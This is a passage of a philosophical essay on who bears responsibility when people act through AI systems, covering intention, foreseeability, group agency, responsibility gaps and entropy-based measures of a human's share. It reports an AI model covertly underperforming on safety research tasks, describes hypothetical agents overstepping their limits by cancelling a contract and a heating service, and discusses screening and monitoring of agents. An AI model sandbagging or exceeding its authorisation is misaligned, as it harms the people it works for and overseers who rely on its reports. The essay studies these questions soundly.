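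The convention faces a difficulty, however, because people also predict one another by assuming beliefs, desires and rationality, as Dennett points out. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have an intention, Topalov and Fritz differ only in degree. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and wants only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. The rule excludes thermostats, as Bennett intends, because one simple mechanism covers everything a thermostat does. A chess engine seems to be a borderline case. Its captures, retreats and sacrifices look very different from one another, but they all come from one procedure, which searches the possible continuations and plays the move with the best score.

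AI agents satisfy Bennett's condition more easily. An agent here is a program that receives a goal and takes a series of actions towards it, such as searching files, writing code or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Its emails and spreadsheet edits may have nothing in common except the goal. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining the behaviour of large language models, which most current agents are built on. If so, "whoever intends the result" may describe the agent as well as the human.

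A better reason for singling out the human is that the human supplied the goal. Fritz's makers built a program that plays for a win in any position, but Topalov decided to use it that week, against Kasparov, in a match that mattered to him, and he could have changed his mind. Similarly, an AI agent told to book a cheap flight has that goal only because somebody wanted to travel.

### Credit and deliberate misuse

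The intention test works better than the final-choice test for some questions of credit. Vigi Varkey chose no moves when he left Rybka to play alone in 2006, but he entered it to win, and it seems natural to call the score his. FIDE's operator, by contrast, handles every piece but is not using the computer for any purpose of his or her own. The operator may privately hope that the human opponent wins, and nobody congratulates him or her afterwards.

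However, intention doesn't determine how much credit someone deserves. Stellwagen had the same aim when he played his computer's rook move as when he gave up his queen five moves later, but people in Maastricht saw only the queen sacrifice as typical of him.

The test works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster has a language model write to 10,000 pensioners. The model chooses every word and decides which pensioner gets which story, and the fraudster never reads the letters. He makes no final choice about any of them, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason, because he wants the pensioners' money and uses the model to get it. He also can't plead ignorance of the details, since he left them to the model on purpose.

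Even when a person intends harm, it can come about in a way they never had in mind. Say a landlord tells an agent to pester a tenant with emails until she moves out. While going through the building's accounts for her address, the agent cancels the heating contract by mistake, and she leaves because of the cold. The landlord got the result he intended, and he is to blame for trying to drive her out, but he did not freeze her out on purpose. His responsibility for the cold depends on whether he should have expected an agent with access to those accounts to do damage there. This rarely happens with an engine that only proposes moves, because the player sees each step before it happens. It becomes more likely as the machine makes more of the choices between the person's instruction and the result.

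### Harm that nobody intended

Most harm from machine advice, unlike fraud, is unintended. A lender who relies on a biased score wants customers who repay their loans, and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis wants the patient to recover. Blame in such cases usually depends on negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A person can be negligent without intending harm or even noticing the risk. Someone who notices a serious risk and takes it anyway, without a good reason, is reckless. Aristotle already denied that ignorance due to carelessness is an excuse.

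A radiologist who glances at a scan and one who studies it carefully both intend to find any cancer, so if both miss it, the intention test gives the same result for both.

People can also foresee a harm without intending it. In Simpson's example of the bombed target, the commander does not intend the civilian's death, since the mission would succeed just as well if the civilian survived. Many philosophers think this lack of intent affects whether the bombing is permissible, but it would be strange to conclude that the commander bears no responsibility for the death. Similarly, a hospital that adopts a system with a known error rate does not want any patient to get a wrong diagnosis, but it knows that some will.

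A defender of the intention test could instead use the broader meaning and hold people responsible for whatever happens in pursuit of their aims. The bank would then be responsible for unfair refusals because it used the score to make loans. This rule is sensible for accountability, since a refused customer needs somebody to complain to. But a bank that tested the score for bias every month would be responsible in the same way as a bank that never tested it, so the rule gives little help in deciding who is to blame.

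### When a person sets only the goal

A player in León chose every move, but someone who uses an AI agent chooses a goal, perhaps approves a few important steps, and leaves the rest to the machine. No human chooses most of the agent's actions, so the final-choice test can't be applied to them. The intention test is the only part of the chess convention that still applies.

AI companies have gone far in this direction with their own research. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and relies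 on ratings by the company's own models, so it is best read as rough.

Other companies describe a similar mixture of human and AI work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model), according to figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

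The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which company has delegated the most. They are also little evidence of how much control people had, because a person who "steers" a code change may have specified every function in it, or may have typed one sentence and done nothing more.

How much of the agents' work people could have read is a more informative measure. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Those tools may work well, but someone who relies on them will often know an agent's goal without knowing how the agent pursued it.

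Software has to take over much of the checking as well. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and Soni reports that the company screens every action before it takes effect. The screening blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. At one second per decision, the same screening would have taken more than 1,700 people working full time.

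Agents can also work for much longer than a game of advanced chess lasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The intention test assumes that the machine serves the user's aim. Kasparov could take this for granted with Fritz, whose bad advice came from the limits of its search. But in November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A user with the right intention may have no way of noticing that such a machine is not fully carrying it out. The user's intention then explains why the work began but not its result.

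An agent that pursues its goal faithfully may still not know what its user would object to. In chess, the rules define winning and the legal moves, so the instruction "win this game" omits nothing important. But most instructions at work omit nearly everything the speaker takes for granted.

### An agent that breaks a contract

Suppose the manager of a small company asks an AI agent to cut its running costs by 15% and gives it access to her email and the company's payments. The company pays a cleaning firm $3,000 a month under a contract that has six months left and can't be cancelled early. The agent emails the firm to cancel and stops the payments. The manager finds out three weeks later, when the firm demands the remaining $18,000.

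The company probably owes the firm compensation whatever the manager intended, because a contract normally binds a company regardless of fault. It is harder to say whether she is to blame.

She intended to save money, not to break a contract, so she is not responsible for the breach under the narrow meaning of the intention test. Under the broad meaning, she is responsible because the agent broke the contract in pursuit of her goal, but she would be just as responsible if she had taken every precaution.

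Foreseeability depends instead on what a reasonable person in her place would have expected. She could not have predicted that the agent would cancel the cleaners' contract, but she could have predicted that a program told to save money and able to cancel contracts might cancel one it shouldn't. As with Jeff, the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. If the description is vague enough, every mistake is foreseeable, including any made by a human employee.

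One way to make foreseeability more precise is to ask whether the risk was large enough to justify a precaution. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from a pier. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Say the manager could have required the agent to ask before cancelling anything. Checking 12 proposed cancellations would have taken her two hours, worth about $100. If there was a 5% chance that the agent would wrongly end a contract at a cost of $18,000, the expected loss was $900, and she was negligent not to check. If the agent made such a mistake in only one job in 1,000, the expected loss was $18, and it was reasonable to let it work alone. She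 may not know which figure is right. If the supplier knew that it was 5% and advertised the agent as safe with contracts, much of the blame belongs to the supplier.

Her password enabled the agent to stop the payments, but authorisation depends on what she permitted. Her instruction to "cut costs" plausibly covers switching to a cheaper phone plan and plausibly does not cover breaking a contract. But the cleaning firm could not see her instructions. It received a cancellation from her address and had good reason to think she had approved it. This is why the law on people who act for others usually considers what outsiders had reason to believe, as well as what the employer allowed.

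Small changes to the story separate the three answers:

| What the manager did | Did she intend the breach? | Was it foreseeable? | Did she authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for lower costs and gave the agent access | No | Yes, if such mistakes are common | Unclear |
| Also told it to cancel nothing without asking her | No | Only if she had reason to think it might ignore this | No |
| Approved a list of 12 cancellations without reading it | No | Yes | Yes |
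| Told it to drop the cleaners whatever the penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Foreseeability seems the best guide to blame, since it corresponds to the knowledge condition and lets us distinguish a careful manager from a careless one. Intention still affects how serious the fault is. The manager who deliberately broke the contract treated the cleaning firm worse than the one who didn't read the list, though the firm lost the same amount of money in both cases.

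Authorisation helps decide whose act the cancellation was, but it is easy to abuse. A director could demand savings of 15% by Friday, forbid the agent in writing to break any contract, and deliberately never check what it does. If only authorisation counted, the written ban would clear him of responsibility.

The manager can also become responsible later, even if she did not intend the breach when she set the goal. If she discovers the cancellation after a week, when a phone call would still restore the contract, and does nothing because she likes the savings, she now intends the breach.

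## Can the human and the machine together be the responsible party?

The manager did not choose to cancel the cleaning contract, and the agent would not have acted without her instruction. Since neither did it alone, one could hold them responsible together as one system. Some of the best arguments for this come from philosophers who were not writing about AI.

### A notebook as part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps a notebook of whatever he learns and looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They count something outside the head as part of a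 person's thinking if it functions like a process we would call thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always carries it, can consult it easily, automatically trusts what he reads in it, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. Fritz does not meet it, because Topalov had never considered many of the lines that appeared on his screen in León.

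The requirement of automatic trust causes more trouble. Kasparov tested Fritz's moves and sometimes dismissed them, so Fritz was not part of his mind. A doctor who accepts every diagnosis from a machine without reading it comes much closer to Otto. The requirement may be fair for memory, since Inga doesn't check hers either. But it means a machine most easily becomes part of a person's thinking when that person no longer evaluates its output.

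Even if an engine did qualify, the argument would not create a new responsible party. Just as the notebook becomes part of Otto, the engine would become part of the player, who would answer for its errors as people answer for their own memory lapses. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, draws on Clark and Chalmers similarly. Parks thinks AI should work like a prosthetic limb, which is valuable because it restores agency to a person, "not because it can walk away on its own".

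### The rope and the rescuers

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argues that the human and the machine together form a new responsible party. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) claims that if an action is possible only with several human and nonhuman participants, all of them carry it out together, as what he calls an extended agency. When a student finds a book through a library's online catalogue, the extended agency includes the student, the database and the software. Hanson holds that responsibility belongs to whoever acts, so he assigns it to the extended agency as a whole.

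In Hanson's hardest example, a murder, one person lures the victim into the street and an accomplice runs the victim down with a car. Hanson concludes that the responsible party consists of both people and the car, though he does not think the car is responsible by itself. He accepts that responsibility requires awareness of the consequences and freedom to choose, which only the two people have. But it also requires that the deed happen, and without the car it would not have happened. In the same way, when two people use a rope to save a toddler from a well, the rope is part of the party responsible for the rescue.

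In *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, Giere replies that being causally necessary is not enough to make an object morally responsible. The murder could not have happened without the victim either, but nobody thinks the victim is part of the responsible party. Hanson excludes factors that are trivial or always present, such as the make of the car and the force of gravity, but the victim is neither. He needs another reason to exclude the victim, and the obvious one, that the victim did not choose to take part, also excludes the car.

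Hanson also points out that the same woman has more responsibility driving a car than riding a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. He thinks this is because she belongs to a different extended agency each time. A simpler explanation is that people owe more care when they can do more harm.

Hanson is more persuasive about cases where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. In Tierra, a computer simulation of evolution, small programs copied themselves and competed for processing time. Parasites appeared, then hosts with immunity, then parasites that could overcome it, and the programmer could not predict any of this. Suppose Eurotransplant, which uses computers to rank patients waiting for donor organs, relied on software that changed this way. Hanson thinks we would eventually have to hold the whole arrangement responsible,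 because nobody could say which part had done what. But blame does not always depend on calculating each part's share in a decision. We can know that a hospital never tested its software, and blame it for that, without knowing how much the software contributed to a particular death.

### When a group is an agent

Companies are a better model for the combined system than ropes, because people already hold them responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out conditions under which a group is an agent in its own right. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) restates them and compares such groups with AI systems. An agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. To be fit to be held responsible, it must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, have reasonable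 access to the information it needs, and control its choices.

List recognises a group agent only where we cannot explain what the group does without ascribing beliefs and goals to the group itself. Acting together is not enough. When workers go on strike, for example, List says the agents are still the individual workers.

| Condition | Centaur | Doctor with a diagnostic system | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
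| Represents how things are | The player and the engine each do, and may disagree | The doctor and the system each do, and may disagree | Yes, in its records and official findings |
| Has goals | The player's goal of winning | The doctor's goal of curing the patient | Yes, in its policies and budget |
| Acts on them | Through the player | Through the doctor | Through its staff and equipment |
| Judges right and wrong | Only the player does | Only the doctor does | Yes, if its ethics and complaints procedures work |
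| Has the information | Often | Only if the doctor can check the advice | Often, since it can compare thousands of cases |
| Has control | Through the player | Through the doctor, if refusal is a real option | Yes, since it can restrict or withdraw the system |

The hospital can reach a decision that most of its decision-makers reject. Suppose three managers are considering a diagnostic system, and hospital policy is to buy it if it is accurate and staff can check its output. The first thinks it meets both requirements. The second thinks it is accurate but staff can't check it, and the third thinks staff can check it but it is inaccurate. Only the first wants to buy it. But if the managers vote on each requirement separately, both pass two to one, and the hospital buys the system. List and Pettit proved more general results of this kind, and List adds that in extreme cases a group can hold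 a view that none of its members shares.

Nothing like this can happen to a centaur, at least while the player approves each move, because the pair never plays a move the player has not chosen. In the second game in León, Fritz and Topalov apparently judged the position differently. It is hard to say what the two of them together believed, but to explain the pawn move we only need to know what Topalov thought, including what he thought of Fritz. The centaur therefore fails List's test for a group agent, so the question of moral judgment does not arise.

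A doctor who uses a diagnostic system and can overrule it is in the same position. If she accepts everything it suggests, its output explains the diagnoses, and there is still no need to assume a third agent. The pair looks more like an organisation if it follows a fixed rule, for example that a second doctor reads the scan whenever the first doctor and the AI disagree. The rule can then lead to a diagnosis that neither the first doctor nor the AI proposed. But somebody had to adopt and enforce the rule, probably the hospital.

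The hospital can meet all six conditions. Its capacity for moral judgment depends on its procedures. List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for organisations that people can argue with about reasons. A family, for example, can ask why the hospital relied on a system, object to the answer and get the policy changed. In *Group Responsibility*, List argues that such organisations bear responsibility in addition to that of their members.

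He also thinks an AI system could in principle meet the conditions by itself, though he did not think any existing system did. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) disagree in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, arguing that robots can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering, and that combining them with people does not create a responsible agent either. Even if they are right about software, the hospital can still be responsible, because its ethics committee consists of people.

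### Too little responsibility or too much

One motive for the combined view is the fear that otherwise nobody will be responsible. Andreas Matthias gave this worry its best-known form in 2004. In a passage that List quotes, he argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot be responsible for what the machines do because they cannot predict it. He said society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

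In 2007 Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out the candidates for responsibility one at a time. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises his argument. The programmers cannot fully control or predict the weapon, and the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine what it does. The weapon acts on reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

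However, unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. Nyholm imagines someone who uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Nobody could have predicted the damage, but the person is responsible for it because they knew the device was unpredictable and used it anyway. Nyholm concludes that a gap could arise only if the machine were an agent in some substantial sense.

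Responsibility gaps can also arise without AI. List discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap. But he warns against declaring something responsible merely because it would be convenient. A hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because nobody else is. Likewise, if a doctor and a diagnostic system together do not meet the conditions for responsibility, the lack of anyone else to blame is no reason to blame the pair.

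Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that moral responsibility is a process that can adapt to new machines. If nobody meets the conditions for one kind of responsibility, we may still be able to demand another, such as an explanation. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise argue that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology.

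Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug this off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and is sorry. Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. People have it if they caused or contributed to a harm they had an obligation to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.

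In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up and skids off the road. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when another person is also responsible. With a real car, the testers, regulators, interface designers and consultants may have to answer too, but it is impractical to question them all and unjust to pick out a few arbitrarily.

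Kiener and Matthias can both be right, because Kiener's answerability is a form of accountability. After a crash, a dozen people may owe the victims an explanation even if none deserves blame. Kiener accepts that an inquiry may find someone at fault, but he challenges his opponents to say why we would need blame when it finds no one at fault. That is a reasonable challenge if everyone took proper care. It also weakens the case for the combined view, because the victims already have plenty of people to question and would gain little from adding "Carol and Dan together" to the list.

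*Uncovering the gap* argues that the responsibility gap in AI comes down to one of two older problems. Either so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which is called the problem of many hands, or we have to accept that collectives can be responsible. A hospital could plausibly be responsible as a collective. Neither option seems to help much with a doctor and one program, since the doctor is the only person in the room and there is no organisation.

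### The person in charge of the pair

Nyholm accepts that people and machines act together, but not that this makes them jointly responsible. He thinks an automated car has a fairly sophisticated kind of agency. It pursues goals within rules, under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over. But a responsible agent must also be able to understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. The human and the car are therefore unequal partners. Humans start, supervise and manage the collaboration, which in his view leaves much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists think.

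He compares two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not spotted, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". But both companies promised to improve their systems. A driver can take the wheel, but only the company can make the sensors better at spotting a truck in bright sunlight. The driver and the company are each in charge of the car in some way, so saying that humans direct the collaboration does not settle which of them should answer for the crash.

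Nyholm's account fits León very well. Kasparov decided what Fritz should analyse, when to stop and whether to listen. It fits less well where supervision is mostly nominal. The readers who accepted false marks on brain scans were supervising the AI, and so is an employee whose agents produce more than she can read. If responsibility depends on supervision, it should depend on the supervision people can actually carry out. Nyholm's conclusion also does not seem to need the idea of collaboration. If people are responsible because they direct the machine, they would be just as responsible if it were merely a tool.

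### What a pair cannot do

Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system miss a tumour, and the patient's family holds the pair responsible. A year later, the doctor works in another city and the supplier has replaced the model. The pair has no address or bank account, so any compensation will come from the doctor, the hospital, the supplier or an insurer.

Hanson sees nothing odd in this. Extended agencies form for a task, he says, and then dissolve as their parts join other combinations. He thinks some punishments work by breaking up a harmful combination, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence. This idea is useful for prevention, since a hospital could stop a doctor from using a system she relies on too heavily. But when a court separates a driver from a car, only the driver is punished.

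Parks adds that a decision loses moral legitimacy if it leaves no recognisable human who can apologise, explain or repair the harm. The doctor can apologise for not checking the scan properly. If she also apologises on behalf of the software, the family seems to gain nothing more, because the software cannot regret the mistake or promise to take more care.

A hospital can take responsibility much better than a human and a machine together can. It has money and insurance, keeps records, and still exists when a case comes to court years later. Its director can apologise for what a predecessor's staff did and promise a new procedure, and the patient's family can return to see whether the hospital kept the promise. This supports Simpson's case for placing responsibility with institutions.

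Someone could try to give a human-machine pair the same advantages. The freestyle team Intagrand kept its handle and its rating for years, and two doctors who share a diagnostic system could form a company and insure it. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible. Financial guarantees or insurance could back this up. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his proposal, objects that such a transfer can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only where independent grounds exist for holding a group responsible. The doctors' company could meet this objection, but only because it would be a small organisation run by people.

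Holding an organisation responsible does not have to excuse the people in it. List still holds members responsible if they knowingly carried out the organisation's action, authorised it or designed how the organisation works. Otherwise a hospital director could approve an untested system and leave the hospital's insurer to bear all the consequences.

### Nine agents and nobody in charge

Assigning responsibility in advance can also change how a team works. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams made up only of AI agents. It built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model.

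In one task, the agents used the records of 400 patients to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 patients, half the number who had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

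In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's safety when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a team.

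Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Compared with a single agent, a team was less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once someone had noticed. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models, and accounting for these three behaviours removed 84% of it.

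Having the agents review one another's work did not close the gap, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not help enough either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though not with every model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. These results add a practical consideration to Kiener's dilemma, since making everyone responsible for the whole may be fair but was less effective in this experiment than making one agent responsible for it.

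The experiment involved only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well in the news task. The safety lead had no reputation, salary or conscience at stake, as far as anyone knows. It presumably did better because its instructions gave it a wider task and the power to carry it out. The lead was responsible in the sense of having a role, which doesn't show that it or the team could deserve blame.

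There is some reason to expect similar results in teams that include people. Psychologists first studied diffusion of responsibility in human bystanders, in the 1960s. A doctor and a software supplier can easily each assume that the other has checked for a certain kind of error. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias fell when researchers made participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A person will also have to face the patient's family, which is a motive the safety lead may have lacked.

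But the safety lead could run the whole program and rewrite any part of it. A hospital that names one doctor as responsible for 200 AI-assisted diagnoses a day does not give her the same power. At two minutes each, she would need nearly seven hours just to read them.

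## Can the human's share in a decision be measured?

Even if a doctor and a diagnostic system cannot be responsible as a pair, an inquiry might try to divide responsibility between her and the people behind the system, assigning perhaps 70% to her and 30% to them. Juries already set percentages of fault in some lawsuits. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, object to such figures for mathematical research done with AI. A percentage has no stable meaning unless one says what it measures, and time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality can give different answers. The contributions also depend on each other. A human may simplify a problem enough for an AI to prove one step, which may then let the human finish the proof.

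Several researchers have proposed measures anyway, and they define what each one measures. The most developed comes from Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University. It measures the share of the final outcome that an observer could not have predicted from the machine alone.

### Entropy and the human's share

Their model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, about 3.3 bits for a tenth, and nothing at all for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

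$$H(Z) = \sum_{z} p(z)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(z)}$$

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. Its outcome is less uncertain than a fair coin's because it usually lands heads.

Learning something relevant reduces uncertainty. The conditional entropy *H(Z|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains about *Z*, on average, once one knows *Y*. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, let *Z* be the action that takes place and *Y* everything on the machine's side, meaning the information it collected, its analysis and the action it selected. They define the human's share as

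$$\frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The human scores 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 if the output gives no information about the action.

Suppose a program advises a lender to approve half of all loan applications. The lender follows the advice 90% of the time, whether it is "yes" or "no". She therefore approves half the applications herself, and anyone who hasn't seen the advice is as uncertain about her decision as about a fair coin, so *H(Z)* is 1 bit. Someone who has seen the advice faces only the uncertainty of the 90% coin. Her share is 0.47 divided by 1, or 0.47. Other rates of agreement give these scores:

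| How often the lender follows the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Someone who departs from the advice in one case out of ten has nearly half the share, which may seem odd. Her departures are rare and therefore surprising, so they account for much of the uncertainty in what she does. Even more oddly, a lender who always does the opposite of what the program advises also scores 0, because her decisions are just as predictable from its advice as those of someone who always obeys.

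Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies them as targets or not, while a human decides whether to fire. The human's share depended mainly on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well a detector tells targets from everything else. Once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share fell below 20%, and at three times it was close to zero, even though the human made the final decision on every object. Whether the human was in the loop or on the loop made no difference, but that result depends on leaving time out of the model, so it does not cover Simpson's operator, whose problem was speed.

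A human should rely less on a good machine if its designers had different priorities. In one case where the machine was three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share was under 10% when the human and the designers weighed mistakes alike. It rose to 40–50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differed more than tenfold. For example, an officer who cares far more about sparing civilians than the designers did would have to discount many of the machine's alarms.

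### Careful agreement and random disagreement

Suppose two doctors use a diagnostic system that is never wrong. One works through every case before accepting its answer, and the other accepts its answers without opening the file. Both agree with it every time, so both score 0.

The careful doctor gets no credit because the model measures only the human's *unique* contribution, and hers duplicates the machine's. The reverse calculation gives the same result: once we know what she concluded by herself, no uncertainty remains, so the machine's unique share is also 0. The two scores therefore need not add up to 100%, and a human score of 0 does not mean that the machine did all the work.

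The opposite problem is that the score also rises when people depart from the advice for no good reason. The doctor described earlier, who catches three of a system's five errors in 100 cases and otherwise agrees, scores 0.19 if the advice and her departures are evenly split between "yes" and "no". A colleague who reads nothing and rejects three recommendations at random also scores 0.19, although the first doctor gets 98 cases right and the second about 92. A doctor who ignores the system and tosses a coin for each case scores 1, the maximum.

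Douer and Meyer's assumptions only partly address this problem. They assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so any uncertainty the machine leaves must come from the human. Under this assumption, a random departure is credited to the human just as a good one is. For the weapon, they also assume a rational human who knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of all the information. Such a person would never decide at random, so a high share does reflect useful knowledge. But the general model does not require rationality, and nobody can assume it when calculating a score from what real people did.

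The model also assumes that the behaviour of the human and the machine doesn't change over time. A doctor who starts out sceptical and stops checking after six months has no single share, although one could calculate a share for each month.

### Calculated, measured and felt

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a simulated factory job to test whether people behave as the model predicts. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so students could not be sure which were defective. A red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the item as defective, and the student accepted or rejected it. The overlap was large for half the students, which made them poor judges, and much smaller for the other half.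 Each student worked with two systems, an accurate one that caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of good items, and a weaker one that caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%.

The calculated share in the table is what a perfectly rational student would have had. The measured share comes from what the students did.

| Student's own judgment | System | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
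| Poor | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the order correctly and came fairly close in three of the four cases. It was far off for the poor judges with the accurate system, who should have left nearly everything to the light but kept overruling it. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Their extra share in the decisions came largely from extra mistakes, so the problem of the dice-rolling doctor also arises in practice.

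A second experiment, with 30 students who were all poor judges, repeated this result, with a calculated share of 12% and a measured share of 43%. It also tested a system with different priorities, which missed almost no defects but flagged 65% of the good items. With this system, the students were right to rely more on themselves, as the calculated share was 73% and the measured share 85%.

Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the poor judges rated their own contribution at 4.3 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the accurate one, while the good judges rated theirs at 4.9 and 3.9. Across both experiments, these ratings closely followed the measured shares. However, the students seem to have based them mostly on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had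 done. Someone who works with an impressive machine may therefore feel less responsible even if they often overrule it. The ratings are weak evidence about guilt, though, because the questions were about contribution and nobody in the experiment had harmed anyone.

### From an average to one decision

All these shares are averages over many decisions. The lender who follows the program 99% of the time has a share of 0.08, but when she overrules it, the decision is plainly hers. If she refuses a creditworthy customer who then loses a house as a result, it would be wrong to say that she contributed only 8% to that decision.

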